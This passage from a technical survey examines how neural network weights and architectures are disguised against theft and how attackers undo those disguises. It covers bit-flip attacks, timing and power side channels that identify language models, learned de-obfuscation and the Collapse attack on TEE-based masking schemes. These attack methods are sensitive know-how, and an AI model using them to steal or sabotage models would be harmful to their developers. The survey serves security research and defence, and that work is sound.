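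The slowdown is also uncertain. KeyObf more than doubled the running time of the four ResNet networks in the test but added only 21% for MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones. For DynaMO, Zhou and colleagues had measured increases of about 4% on a workstation and 1% on a phone, far below the 86% in the table. The two teams used different models and machines. Small images may explain part of the gap, since they need little computing and the fixed time needed to run each extra layer is then a larger share of the total.

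### A different network on every device

Adversarial examples made on one phone would still work on the others if the disguised copies were functionally equivalent, a criticism that Zhang and colleagues make of earlier tools. VeilNN therefore changes each copy's behaviour slightly. It takes the singular value decomposition of a weight matrix and shifts the singular values by small random amounts Δ:

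W = UΣVᵀ → U(Σ + Δ)Vᵀ

Each user's copy gets different shifts. These shifts move the boundaries between classes, so an altered image that just crosses a boundary in one copy may not cross it in another.

The reported defence success rate of 49.19% is the share of transferred attacks that failed, so just over half still worked. This average covers five attack methods, although the paper's summary lists four types, and the individual results range from 43.74% to 57.71%. In a separate comparison, VeilNN defended better than training a new model for each device. As the attacks grew stronger, VeilNN's success rate fell from 56.92% to 35.29%, while retraining's fell from 44.29% to 29.83%. VeilNN also uses far fewer resources than retraining, but it loses some accuracy. At the recommended noise levels, the copies' performance differed from the original's by 3.29% on average.

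The defence also depends on keeping the original model secret. At one of these noise levels, attacks built on another user's copy succeeded 45.51% of the time, but attacks built on the original succeeded 80.03% of the time. An attacker who can remove what VeilNN added to a copy therefore has a much better starting point.

### Is finding the injected neurons exponentially hard?

VeilNN also injects groups of dummy neurons whose contributions to the next layer cancel. Zhang and colleagues state that finding these groups in a layer of n neurons takes time proportional to 2ⁿ, the number of possible subsets of the neurons. A layer of 64 neurons has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ subsets, too many to try.

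But an attacker doesn't have to try them, because the previous section described two faster methods. CANON groups neurons that behave alike, and Jiang and colleagues calculate that its first stage takes one ordinary run of the network for each test input. Standard linear algebra can find cancelling groups in which no two neurons are alike.

If VeilNN applies the formula above to a whole weight matrix, the random shifts preserve the telltale relations between neurons that they were meant to remove. Because the formula limits each shift to a small fraction of its singular value, the shifts have the same effect as multiplying every neuron's incoming weights by one common matrix. Two neurons with incoming weights (1, 2) and (2, 4) will still have proportional weights, whatever that matrix is. For the same reason, outgoing weights that cancelled before still cancel.

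VeilNN also allows noise on individual weights, which would break the exact relations. But as the previous section explained, noise strong enough to hide the neurons also changes the model's answers.

### Comparing copies from several devices

Zhang and colleagues concede that an attacker can reconstruct the original neurons and weights by statistically comparing copies from several devices. The injected neurons differ from copy to copy, so the attacker can identify the real ones by finding those that recur in every copy, then average their weights to reduce the noise. If the noise is independent in each copy and averages to zero, averaging four copies halves the typical error and averaging a hundred cuts it to a tenth.

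VeilNN produces a new copy for each user, so an attacker may also be able to collect copies easily by installing the same app from several accounts.

Designers respond by injecting, splitting and fusing layers differently in each copy, so that the copies no longer line up. But an attacker can add, join, separate or multiply the matrices as described above and then compare the copies. Noise makes these steps less exact, and it is unclear how many copies an attacker would need. The attackers in the published tests had either a single copy or the original, and none combined several copies.

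### Moving the weights around in memory

Variety is more effective when an attack depends on where the weights are stored. In a bit-flip attack, someone who shares a computer with the victim changes individual bits in the victim's memory. One method, Rowhammer, reads certain rows of a memory chip so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. Flipping a few well-chosen bits is enough to ruin a network. In tests reported in *ObfusBFA* (Yan, Qiu and Zhang, 2025), ten flips reduced the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, from 75.84% to 0.10%.

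Reversing a random branching instruction rarely does much harm. The researchers reversed 154,554 of them, one at a time, in a mathematics library used by neural networks. Only 85 of the changes made the network less accurate, and another 148 caused crashes or timeouts.

ObfusBFA makes the attacker miss the important bits by inserting identity layers, zero neurons and do-nothing instructions at random places. These additions move everything after them to new addresses. For example, if a vulnerable weight is 4,000 bytes from the start of the model and the tool inserts 100 four-byte dummy weights before it, the weight moves to byte 4,400. The tool chooses a new layout each time the model loads. It can also rebuild the library's code in under a second, and the researchers suggest doing this about every ten minutes.

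With ObfusBFA, the same attack left ResNet-50 at 75.85% accuracy. Across five networks, accuracy stayed within three percentage points of the original. Attacks that aim at a particular wrong answer succeeded at most 21.4% of the time, compared with 76.78% to 100% without the defence. When the attacker knew about the defence and flipped extra bits around each target, the highest success rate rose only slightly, to 22.9%, but attacks on overall accuracy reduced accuracy by about nine percentage points on two of the networks. On a small network, the defence increased the running time by 6.6%.

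Zero neurons and identity layers are the easiest additions to recognise in a model file, but the researchers assume that the attacker cannot read the altered copy or the random choices behind it. They do assume that the attacker knows the original model and how ObfusBFA works. Knowing the original helps far less than against VeilNN, because a bit-flip attack needs a weight's current address as well as its value. ObfusBFA would not stop a phone's owner, who can read the model's memory and find the new addresses.

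## Can extra operations disguise a network from someone who watches it run?

Extra operations can mislead an attacker who cannot read a model but can see how long its steps take and how much memory they use. The disguise is much weaker if the attacker has the tool that made it, because they can disguise thousands of other networks and train a program to reverse the changes. Running every model in one fixed shape hides more, but a small model then takes as many computing resources to run as a large one.

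An attacker who watches a network run might rent part of the same cloud server, or own a device that encrypts its memory. They can still measure side channels, which are effects of running the model, such as the time it takes, its memory traffic and its power use.

### What timing and memory traffic reveal

The simplest measurement is the total running time. Layers run one after another, and *Stealing Neural Networks via Timing Side Channels* (2018) found that the total grows linearly with the number of layers. Suppose an attacker times two similar networks on the same kind of chip, and the one with 10 layers takes 7 milliseconds while the one with 20 takes 12. Each extra layer adds half a millisecond, so a victim model that takes 17 milliseconds probably has 30 layers. But wider layers also take longer, so the attacker cannot distinguish depth from width using the total time alone.

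Measurements of each operation are more useful to an attacker. A ReLU step reads and writes one number per neuron, so its memory traffic reveals the size of the layer. One layer's output is the next layer's input, so the attacker can also work out the sizes of neighbouring layers. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey, describes an attack that uses memory traffic to recover a network's structure even when all the data in memory is encrypted.

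DeepSniffer, a well-known attack from this period, learns from examples. An early version, *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (2019), ran 8,500 random networks on a GPU and recorded a trace of each run, which lists the measurements for every operation in order. It then trained a small neural network to identify a network's layers from its trace.

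*NeurObfuscator* (Li, He and colleagues, 2021) compared how much different leaks help an attacker guess a network's layers. It used the layer error rate, which is the number of layers the attacker would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the guess, divided by the true number of layers. Two corrections to a 20-layer network give a rate of 0.1. For networks that classify small images, timing alone gave error rates of about 0.08 to 0.13, and adding memory and cache measurements lowered them to 0.013 or less. These figures favour the attacker because the measurements came from NVIDIA's own profiling tool, not a noisy side channel.

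### Padding the architecture

NeurObfuscator was designed to change a network's trace without changing its function. False shapes in the model file would not help, since this attacker never sees the file. The tool instead makes eight kinds of change to what the GPU does. Four affect the apparent sequence of layers:

- It splits a convolution into two or four smaller ones.
- It inserts an identity layer.
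- It adds a side layer whose weights are all zero, so that its output changes nothing.
- It stops the compiler from merging a convolution with the steps that follow, so the GPU runs more separate operations.

The other four change how large a layer appears. The tool can duplicate channels and adjust the next layer's weights, surround filters with zeros, or add arrays of zeros to a result. It can also change the schedule, which sets how the GPU divides a layer into blocks. For example, dividing 128 positions as 4 × 8 × 4 or as 1 × 8 × 16 gives the same result but different timing and memory traffic.

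Identity and zero layers are easy to spot in a model file but harder to recognise in a trace, because a GPU normally takes as long to multiply by zero as by any other number.

That time is also the cost of the disguise. A zero-weight side layer adds 70% to 130% to the running time of the layer it accompanies, and splitting a layer into four adds 38% to 49%. The developer therefore sets a time budget, and the tool searches for the best places to make changes:

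1. Generate 16 random combinations of changes.
2. Run each disguised network, attack its trace with trained layer predictors, and record the error rate and running time.
3. Keep the better half, combine them in pairs and change the results slightly at random.
4. Repeat for about 20 generations.

Each combination receives the score

E / (ε + ((T − T_B) / T₀)²)

where E is the average error rate, T the running time, T_B the time allowed and T₀ the original time. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The score is highest when the attack makes many errors and the running time is close to the budget.

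Disguising ResNet-18 raised the attack's error rate to 2.44, or 44 corrections for 18 layers, and increased running time by 2%. In a separate test, the attack estimated that a disguised convolution had 207 input and 93 output channels, when it actually had 64 and 128. The disguise slowed that layer by 2%.

A high error rate can overstate how well a network is hidden. A blank guess has an error rate of exactly 1, because every layer is missing. If a tool split every layer into four, an attacker who read the disguised network perfectly would have an error rate of 3, but could undo the disguise by counting every four layers as one. Li and colleagues tested only predictors trained on undisguised networks, so the predictors could not have learned patterns like this.

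### When the decoy is better than the original

An attacker who extracts only the architecture still has to train it. Zhou, Ren and Xu (2022) pointed out in *ObfuNAS* that a very different architecture may perform better than the original. They took a network with 77.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. A decoy chosen for how much it differed from that network reached 93.02% when trained.

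ObfuNAS therefore looks for the decoy that trains worst. It assumes that the attacker reads the decoy's architecture perfectly and can train it as well as the developer could. Some of its seven changes make the network wider or deeper, or enlarge its filters. Others replace a fixed operation with a trainable one. For example, averaging a 3-by-3 square is the same as a convolution with nine weights of 1/9, but an attacker who starts from random weights has to learn them. ObfuNAS also adds shortcuts between layers and multiplies their outputs by zero. The attacker doesn't know about the zeros and trains a network in which the shortcuts are active.

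An evolutionary search picks the least accurate decoy within a limit on arithmetic operations. Training every candidate would take too long, so the researchers also used public collections that list or predict the accuracy of many architectures. For three networks from one such collection, an attacker would reach these accuracies on CIFAR-10:

| Original | ObfuNAS decoy | NeurObfuscator decoy |
|---|---|---|
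| 84.61% | 82.65% | 87.11% |
| 89.63% | 87.02% | 91.73% |
| 93.67% | 92.94% | 93.53% |

The comparison leaves out NeurObfuscator's compiler and scheduling changes. The ObfuNAS decoy with the largest accuracy drop, 2.6 percentage points, needed about 14% more arithmetic, while the other two needed no extra. For eight networks trained on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, the decoys' accuracy stayed within 0.4 points of the originals', and some decoys were slightly more accurate.

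Zhou and colleagues argue that even one point of accuracy matters to people who search for the best architectures. It would matter less to a thief who only wants a working product. The thief could also delete some of the decoy's connections, retrain it and keep the deletions that improve accuracy.

### Learning to reverse the tool

Ahmadi, Alrahis and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroUnlock*, attacked NeurObfuscator by learning its habits. Their attacker has privileged access to the victim's GPU and a copy of the tool, which is public. The attack has four steps:

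1. Generate 5,000 random networks, run them on the GPU and train a predictor that reads layers from traces.
2. Generate another 2,000 networks, disguise them with NeurObfuscator and read the disguised layers from their traces.
3. Train a translation model, of the kind then used for human languages, to turn disguised sequences into the originals. Each layer is a word such as "conv2d 3 64 3 1 1", which gives its type, channels, filter size and other settings.
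4. Read the victim's disguised sequence from its trace and translate it.

On 200 random networks kept out of training, translation cut the average error rate from 0.62 to 0.20. On four well-known networks, two VGGs and two ResNets, it fell from 0.64 to 0.31, which still leaves about three corrections for every ten layers. The researchers also assumed that the attacker would get the layer sizes exactly right.

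They also built substitutes for VGG-11 and used them to make adversarial examples. These fooled the victim 98% of the time when the substitute had the true architecture, 75% when it had the recovered one and 0.3% when it had the disguised one. The last figure probably exaggerates the protection, because the disguised substitute had learned nothing after 30 rounds of training, and an attacker would notice this and try another architecture. An ordinary ResNet-34, which anyone can download, achieved 88%, so stealing the architecture had little benefit for this purpose.

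In response, Ahmadi and colleagues proposed ReDLock, which decides at random whether to split each layer, add an identity layer after it, or give it a zero-weight side layer. It makes 20 versions and keeps the one with the highest error rate. NeuroUnlock lowered the error rate on random networks only from 0.74 to 0.60. But ReDLock doubled the running time, while NeurObfuscator increased it by 37% in the same comparison.

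### A public recipe and a short list of candidates

An attacker doesn't need to guess ReDLock's random choices. They want the original architecture A, given the trace t, and Bayes' rule gives

P(A | t) ∝ P(t | A) × P(A)

P(A) is the probability that the developer used A, and P(t | A) is the probability that the tool turns A into a network with trace t. If the tool is public, the attacker can estimate P(t | A) by disguising each candidate many times. Making 200 random versions of each of 50 candidates would take 10,000 runs, not far above the 7,000 networks generated for NeuroUnlock.

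The list of candidates is often short because many developers use a standard design. A reading with 30% errors may then be enough to tell ResNet-20 from ResNet-32. ReDLock only adds or splits layers, so the attacker can also rule out every candidate with more layers than the trace shows. An original architecture is safer because it is not on the list.

Later researchers have been more optimistic. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) calls architecture obfuscation particularly effective for protecting proprietary designs. Yan and colleagues argue in the ObfusBFA study that random additions greatly expand the attacker's search space. But the size of that space matters only if the attacker has to search it, as with the 768! orders of a shuffled layer.

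### One shape for every model

A developer can avoid this problem by padding every model to the same depth and width. If the traces are identical, P(t | A) is the same for every architecture that fits within those dimensions, so the attacker learns only the maximum size, even if the developer publishes the method.

The amount of extra arithmetic that padding adds depends on how much the models differ. Suppose the fixed shape has 24 layers of width 1,024, and the real model has 12 layers of width 768. The arithmetic in a layer's matrix multiplications grows with the square of its width, so the padded model needs 2 × (1,024/768)² ≈ 3.6 times as much arithmetic as the real one.

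The runs must also look alike in every measurement the attacker can make. *NNReArch* (2022), a defence against attackers who record a chip's electromagnetic emissions, has a secure mode that cancels the differences between layers and a balance mode that only increases the number of architectures the attacker has to consider. On chips that skip zeros to save time, padding made of zeros may run faster than real layers. *NeuroPlug* (2024) describes HuffDuff, an attack on such chips that infers filter sizes from the smaller number of multiplications at the edge of an image.

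Oblivious RAM, a technique that hides which memory addresses a program uses, is also slow. According to *SparseLock* (2023), reading one address among N takes at least log N accesses, or about 20 for a million addresses. Ahmadi and colleagues put the slowdown at roughly tenfold. The number of accesses still depends on the model, so hiding the model's size would also require padding.

### Side channels of language models

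Newer GPUs often restrict the detailed counters that earlier attacks used, so Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *Energon*, used power and temperature readings, which an ordinary user could still request. They took seven readings a second for two minutes while each of eight public language models ran. A classifier identified the model's family with 89% average accuracy. Within one family of four models, it always found the right number of attention heads. However, the classifier was choosing among known models, so these results do not show that the method could determine the architecture of an unfamiliar one.

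In *PAGE404*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) found a leak between GPU partitions that are supposed to isolate customers from one another. NVIDIA's GH200 chip automatically moves frequently used data from the main processor's memory to the GPU's. All the partitions share the driver that handles these moves, so when one customer's model keeps the driver busy, another customer's data moves more slowly. A classifier trained on these delays identified, with up to 94% accuracy, which of 20 language models was running. When it was trained on one cloud provider's machine and tested on another's, accuracy fell to 72%, still far above the 5% expected from guessing.

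NVIDIA responded to one of the two attacks by advising users to disable power and temperature readings for sensitive uses, but it did not consider the PAGE404 leak a security issue because the leaked information was coarse. *CloakLM* (2026), a defence against weight theft, likewise treats timing attacks as much weaker than attacks that recover weights.

Recent defences mostly try to close the leak instead of changing the network. Nazaraliyev and colleagues suggest separate counters and isolated driver work for each partition. For small processors, *PermuteV* (2025) describes ShuffleV, which shuffles instructions and inserts dummy ones in hardware without changing the software. None of these attacks on language models was tested against architecture padding, and Ahmadi and colleagues left transformers for future work.

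Padding cannot stop one recent attack, because part of the attack relies only on the model's answers. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates a model's width from the probabilities the model reports for its chosen tokens. The model computes its scores for all possible tokens from a vector of d numbers, where d is the width of the residual stream. A table of scores for many prompts therefore has rank at most d, however many tokens it covers. The attack samples each prompt repeatedly until it has a table for the same tokens under many prompts, then estimates the table's rank.

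To find the depth, the researchers send long prompts and time the responses. For a prompt of ℓ tokens and a model with L layers, they use

time ≈ βLℓ²d + α

and estimate α and β from models whose architecture they know. Across 32 open models, the estimated width was off by 23% on average. For models with at least three billion parameters, the estimates of depth and total size were off by about half. The attack typically needed around 400 billion tokens per model, which would cost $400,000 at an illustrative price of $1 per million.

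If a developer pads a model from width 768 to 1,024 without changing its function, its answers stay the same, and so does the rank of the table. Extra layers could distort only the depth estimate, which is based on timing. Running a 30-layer model as 40 layers would make that estimate about a third higher.

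## What changes when secure hardware keeps the secret transformation?

With a trusted execution environment (TEE), a developer can ship weights that produce wrong outputs on their own, because the TEE corrects the results while the model runs. The correction must take far less computation than the multiplication left to the graphics processor (GPU), which rules out adding a fresh random number to every weight. Reordering, rescaling and two kinds of structured mask require little enough computation, and every efficient combination of these four fits a single formula.

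### Leaving out half of a symmetry

In a standalone disguise, a developer who reorders one layer must also change the next layer's weights to match. With a TEE, the developer can leave the next layer's weights unchanged, because the TEE restores the original order of the first layer's outputs before passing them on.

Let X be a layer's inputs, with one row for each token or example, and let W be its weights. Most designs divide the work as follows:

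1. Before shipping the model, the developer turns W into a disguised matrix W̃ and gives the TEE the key.
2. When the model runs, the GPU computes XW̃.
3. The TEE uses the key to turn XW̃ into XW.
4. The TEE applies the activation function or normalisation and sends the result back to the GPU as the next layer's input.

The device's owner can read everything on the GPU, including W̃, but not the key or the corrected result inside the TEE. Splitting the work between the GPU and the TEE suits neural networks because most of their computation is matrix multiplication and convolution. Convolutions account for 93.5% of the computation in VGG19, an image classifier, according to *SOTER* (Shen, Qi and colleagues, 2022).

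Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, state the condition that makes such a design worthwhile. If C stands for the cost of an operation, then

C(disguising W) + C(correcting the result) ≪ C(XW)

where ≪ means "is much smaller than". If the condition fails, the TEE might as well do the multiplication itself.

### Why a random mask on every weight costs too much

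Suppose the developer adds a mask R to the weights, with an independent random number for every entry. The GPU then returns X(W + R) = XW + XR, and the TEE has to compute XR and subtract it. For a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, computing XW takes 768² = 589,824 multiplications for each row of X. Computing XR takes just as many, so the TEE saves no multiplications by using the GPU.

The TEE can't calculate XR in advance because it depends on the user's input. Storing R is also a problem because R is as large as W. Xiong, Sun and colleagues point out in *LoRO* that the masks for a language model with seven billion weights could take up several gigabytes, while TEEs on user devices typically have at most 128 MB of secure memory. The TEE could regenerate R from a short random seed instead of storing it, but it would still have to multiply X by R.

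Masking the inputs instead has the same problem. The TEE adds a random M to X, the GPU returns (X + M)W, and the TEE subtracts MW. The TEE chooses M, so it can compute MW before the user's input arrives, but each new M requires another full multiplication.

In *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) measured how long the noise correction takes on LLaMA-3 8B, a language model with eight billion weights. With fresh noise, the correction for one large matrix took more than 70 milliseconds per layer. When the TEE instead mixed ten stored noise vectors whose effects had been precomputed, it took 0.23 milliseconds. For a prompt of 128 tokens, the wait for the first word of the answer was 187 seconds with fresh noise and 3.61 seconds with stored noise. Designers therefore have a strong reason to reuse noise, and a later section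 explains how attackers exploit that reuse.

The ShadowNet scheme avoids this overhead in another way. It uses a dense mask but gives the GPU some information about the mask so that the GPU can help with the correction. Zhou and colleagues note that this information also helps an attacker.

### Four cheap corrections

The disguises that take little computation all have a structure that lets the TEE recover the correct result quickly. If the input is x = (2, 1) and the weight matrix W has the rows (1, 3) and (4, −2), the correct result is xW = (6, 4). The table shows what happens to this calculation under each disguise.

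| Disguise | W̃ | Rows of W̃ | GPU's result | Correction in the TEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column permutation | WΠ | (3, 1), (−2, 4) | (4, 6) | Swap the two numbers |
| Column scaling | WD | (2, 1.5), (8, −1) | (12, 2) | Divide by 2 and 0.5 |
| Sparse mask | W + S | (1, 3), (4, 3) | (6, 9) | Subtract (0, 5) |
| Low-rank mask | W + ABᵀ | (4, 2), (10, −4) | (18, 0) | Subtract (12, −4) |

Π is a permutation matrix, which here swaps the two columns. D is a diagonal matrix that multiplies the first column by 2 and the second by 0.5.

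A sparse mask S is zero almost everywhere. In the example, it adds 5 to only the bottom right weight. The TEE multiplies this 5 by the second input, which is 1, and subtracts the result.

A low-rank mask changes every weight, but the TEE can build it from two narrow matrices, A and B. Here A is the column (1, 2) and Bᵀ is the row (3, −1), so the mask ABᵀ has the rows (3, −1) and (6, −2). For x = (2, 1), the TEE can calculate xA = 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4 and then 4 × (3, −1) = (12, −4), instead of multiplying x by the whole mask.

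The savings are larger for larger matrices. For each row of X in a layer with 768 inputs and outputs, undoing a permutation takes no arithmetic, and undoing the scaling takes 768 divisions. Correcting for a sparse mask takes one multiplication for each weight the mask changes. If A and B have two columns each, the low-rank correction takes 3,072 multiplications, about 0.5% of the number in the original product.

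### Schemes that reorder or rescale

Li, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *TransLinkGuard*, use permutations to protect transformers. As the section on symmetries explained, a developer can reorder a transformer's residual stream without changing the model's output if every layer uses the same order. TransLinkGuard gives each layer a different secret order πᵢ and changes the attention weights to

W_Q → πᵢᵀW_Q, W_K → πᵢᵀW_K, W_V → πᵢᵀW_V, W_O → W_Oπᵢ

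If the layer receives its input in the order πᵢ, then πᵢ and πᵢᵀ cancel and attention works as usual. The next layer uses the order πᵢ₊₁, so the TEE has to rearrange the stream between layers.

An attacker could work out the new order by comparing the numbers that enter the TEE with those that leave it. To prevent this, the TEE adds noise to the values it sends to the second matrix of the feed-forward layer. It then removes the noise's effect from the GPU's result and rearranges the result for the next layer.

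The TEE did less than 0.1% of the arithmetic on five transformers, and 0.0115% on LLaMA2-7B. This count excludes calculating the noise's effect on the weights, which Li and colleagues assume the developer or the TEE does in advance. Measurements by Saini and colleagues suggest that this step would take up most of the running time if the TEE used fresh noise for every token.

Soter, a scheme by Shen and colleagues, scales all the weights of a layer by one secret number μ, and the TEE later multiplies the result by 1/μ. Soter does this for a random selection of layers and runs the others entirely inside the TEE. It reduced response time by up to 72.6% compared with running the whole model in the TEE. The layers that stay inside probably account for most of the remaining response time. When Li and colleagues kept a fifth of the layers in the TEE in their own comparison, the TEE did about 20%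 of the arithmetic.

TSQP, a 2025 scheme, scales the weights of quantized networks, which store weights as small integers with a scale factor that converts them back to ordinary values. According to Zhou and colleagues, TSQP combines scaling the weights with training a "dissimilar" version of the model.

### Schemes that add a mask

A sparse mask can greatly reduce a network's accuracy if the developer chooses the right weights to change. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *NNSplitter*, changed 275 of the 11.17 million weights in ResNet-18. Its accuracy on small photographs in ten categories fell from 93.07% to 10%, which is no better than guessing. Changing 275 randomly chosen weights left it at about 91%.

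NNSplitter uses reinforcement learning to find sensitive filters, trying different choices and favouring those that reduce accuracy most. Within these filters, it changes only weights that are almost equal to a constant c, so the TEE can store their positions and the single number c instead of 275 separate original values. For ResNet-18, c is −0.0012, and each changed weight was originally within 0.00008 of it. The corrected network therefore isn't exactly the original, but its accuracy was the same to two decimal places.

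LoRO changes every weight with low-rank masks. In the published abstract, Xiong and colleagues report that it multiplied response time by 1.49 on average, while running the whole model in the TEE multiplied it by 112. LoRO also builds the masks for all layers from a few shared factors, which reduces the secure memory it needs from gigabytes to tens of megabytes.

For an n × n matrix and a mask of rank r (the number of columns in A and B), the correction takes 2nr multiplications per row of X instead of n². This reduces computation by a factor of n/(2r), which is much smaller than the exponential saving the abstract describes. With n = 768 and r = 2, the factor is 192.

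The saving also makes the mask less random. The mask in the table changes all four weights, but its second row is twice its first, a pattern that an independent random mask would not have.

### Decoy kernels for convolutions

ConvShatter, described in *MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, January 2026), applies a similar idea to convolutional networks. A kernel is the set of weights that produces one output channel. ConvShatter subtracts a secret combination of random "common" kernels from every original kernel in a layer. It gives the GPU the altered kernels, the common kernels and some decoys, all in a shuffled order.

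Suppose each kernel is a single number. The original kernels are 5 and 8, the common kernel is 4, and the secret coefficient is 0.5. ConvShatter subtracts 0.5 × 4 = 2 from both originals, so the GPU receives 3, 6 and 4, plus a decoy such as 7. For the input 10, the GPU returns 30, 60, 40 and 70. The TEE ignores the 70 and adds half of the 40 to each of the first two results. This gives 50 and 80, the same results the original kernels would have given.

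ConvShatter also shuffles the input channels within each kernel and masks the inputs. In the reported test, it processed images at 71.3% of the speed of the baseline TEE–GPU system. GroupCover, an earlier scheme that mixes groups of kernels, reached 56.2%. Both figures average just two measurements on AlexNet, an old and fairly simple image classifier, so they are weak evidence of how much either scheme would slow down larger networks.

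Zheng and colleagues also report that an attacker's surrogate reached only 0.56 times the black-box baseline. The attacker can ignore the disguised weights and use the black-box attack instead, so the lower result isn't extra protection.

### Little arithmetic can still take a long time

Counting multiplications makes the corrections look almost free, but a TEE is much slower than a GPU. Zhou and colleagues timed each of the four basic disguises on a layer with 768 inputs and outputs and a text of 768 tokens:

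| Disguise | GPU multiplication | Correction in the TEE |
|---|---|---|
| Column scaling | 0.23 ms | 0.87 ms |
| Column permutation | 0.23 ms | 4.12 ms |
| Low-rank mask (rank 2) | 0.26 ms | 5.93 ms |
| Sparse mask | 0.24 ms | 7.43 ms |

Every correction took longer than the multiplication it corrected. Reordering needs no arithmetic, but it took almost five times as long as scaling because the TEE has to move all the numbers in memory.

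With all four disguises combined, one block of the language model BERT-Base took 856 milliseconds to run. The corrections took 467 milliseconds and transfers between the TEE and the GPU took 321, while the GPU's calculations took only about 5. The prototype ran Python inside the TEE and exchanged data through network-style connections, so better software could probably reduce these times considerably.

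The split still saves time despite these delays, because the TEE would take even longer to do the whole multiplication. LoRO's slowdown is a factor of 1.49, compared with 112 for running the whole model in the TEE, which shows how much a good implementation can gain. But the TEE's share of the arithmetic can be a very misleading guide to speed, so a developer should judge a scheme by its running time on the intended device.

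### Every combination fits one formula

A developer might hope to get a stronger disguise by stacking several of these changes, for example by reordering, masking, rescaling and reordering again. Zhou and colleagues proved that any efficient combination of the four, in any order and with any number of steps, has the form

W̃ = (W + S + L)DΠ

where S is a sparse matrix, L is a low-rank matrix, D is a diagonal matrix with no zeros on its diagonal, and Π is a permutation. The proof uses seven rules to simplify any sequence of steps:

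| Steps | Replacement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| D₁D₂ | D₁₂ | Two scalings make one scaling |
| Π₁Π₂ | Π₁₂ | Two reorderings make one reordering |
| ΠD | D′Π | The scaling can come first if its factors change places |
| (W + L)M | WM + L′ | Scaling or reordering keeps a low-rank mask low-rank |
| (W + S)M | WM + S′ | Scaling or reordering keeps a sparse mask sparse |
| L₁ + L₂ | L₁₂ | The ranks add up at most |
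| S₁ + S₂ | S₁₂ | The numbers of changed weights add up at most |

M stands for either a scaling or a permutation. The proof first uses the fourth and fifth rules to separate the masks from W. It then uses the first three rules to collect all the scalings and permutations into one D and one Π, and the last two to merge the masks. This gives WDΠ + L* + S*. The proof then moves the masks inside the brackets by multiplying them by the inverse of DΠ, which leaves them low-rank and sparse, respectively.

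The small matrix from before, with the rows (1, 3) and (4, −2), shows how this works. Suppose the developer swaps the columns, multiplies them by 2 and 10, and then adds 5 to the bottom right weight:

(1, 3), (4, −2) → (3, 1), (−2, 4) → (6, 10), (−4, 40) → (6, 10), (−4, 45)

The formula gives the same matrix if the mask comes first. The developer adds 0.5 to the bottom left weight, multiplies the columns by 10 and 2, and then swaps them:

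(1, 3), (4, −2) → (1, 3), (4.5, −2) → (10, 6), (45, −4) → (6, 10), (−4, 45)

The mask is now 0.5 instead of 5 because the scaling multiplies it by 10 afterwards.

Combining these transformations therefore always produces another transformation in the same family. A hundred secret permutations of the same columns are no harder to undo than one, because together they are one permutation. Extra masks can increase the rank or the number of changed weights, but they also increase the computation needed for the correction. For a layer with 768 inputs and outputs, a low-rank correction takes as much computation as the original multiplication once the rank reaches 384.

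A single method that can undo the formula works on every scheme in the family. Zhou and colleagues built such an attack, called Collapse, and fit seven published schemes into the formula, including TransLinkGuard, Soter, TSQP, NNSplitter and LoRO. Only one of the seven, ArrowCloak from *Game of Arrows* (2025), combines several of the basic disguises.

The formula covers only the changes to the weight matrix. For TSQP, W is the matrix after the special training, so the theorem doesn't show how to reverse that training. The formula also doesn't describe the noise that some schemes add to their inputs.

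The main step of ConvShatter, which is not among the seven, belongs to the same family. If each column of W lists the weights of one kernel, ConvShatter subtracts the same column q from every column. This is a low-rank mask of rank one, and it leaves the differences between kernels intact. In the example above, the exposed kernels 3 and 6 are as far apart as the originals 5 and 8. The theorem as stated doesn't cover the whole scheme, because the decoys add extra columns and shuffling the input channels reorders the rows.

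To use a transformation outside this family, a developer has to mix columns with one another, as GroupCover does. Zhou and colleagues propose a version that needs less computation. It pairs the columns and replaces each pair with two combinations of its members. In their timing test, correcting for this mixing took 11.61 milliseconds, nearly three times as long as undoing a permutation.

### What the exposed weights can do alone

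The main advantage over a standalone disguise is that a thief can't copy the model file into another app and use it. Zhou and colleagues tested this on four transformers with five published disguises and the full formula. They gave the attacker 1% of the training data and compared starting points for building a surrogate. The averages below cover ten combinations of model and task.

| Starting point | Average accuracy |
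|---|---|
| Original weights | 91.11% |
| Public checkpoint (black-box baseline) | 62.51% |
| Disguised weights | 39.61–41.07%, depending on the disguise |

This attacker would have done better to ignore the disguised weights and start from the public checkpoint. Accuracy with the disguised weights was close to random guessing, for example between 0.86% and 1.94% on an image task with 100 categories.

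Disguised weights that fail at first may still be useful after more training. In the NNSplitter study, an attacker with 10% of the training data raised the accuracy of a disguised VGG-11 network from 10.78% to 48.75%, compared with 92.39% for the original. The disguise left nearly all of the network's weights unchanged, so the attacker had to repair the damage from only 876.

Scaling a network's weights may not change the labels it predicts. In a ReLU network without biases or shortcuts between layers, multiplying each layer's weights by a positive factor multiplies all the final scores by the same number, so the highest score still belongs to the same label. If a developer exposed all the layers of such a network and scaled each by its own secret factor, as Soter does for the layers it exposes, a thief could use the classifier without undoing the scaling. Biases, shortcuts or layers that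 stay inside the TEE prevent this.

The split also doesn't stop an attacker from collecting the model's corrected answers on the original device and training a surrogate on them.

An attacker needs the secret orders to use TransLinkGuard's exposed weights elsewhere, unlike with a standalone shuffled network. Li and colleagues calculate that the chance of guessing a layer's order is 1 in d!, where d is the width of the model. As with a standalone shuffle, this number matters little if there is a faster way to find the order than guessing. A permutation moves the weights without changing their values, so an attacker who has a similar model can compare the two to look for the order.

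## How does a public pretrained model help an attacker undo the disguise?

Developers often make a protected model by fine-tuning a public checkpoint, which means training a freely available network a little further on their own data. Fine-tuning barely changes the directions of the network's weight vectors. An attacker can therefore match each disguised vector with its public counterpart to find the secret order, then compare the lengths of the two to find the secret scale. ArrowCloak, a defence from 2025, prevents this comparison by adding a mask, but an attack from August 2026 finds and removes the mask. The attack needs the checkpoint the developer started from, and it failed when given another model of the same architecture.

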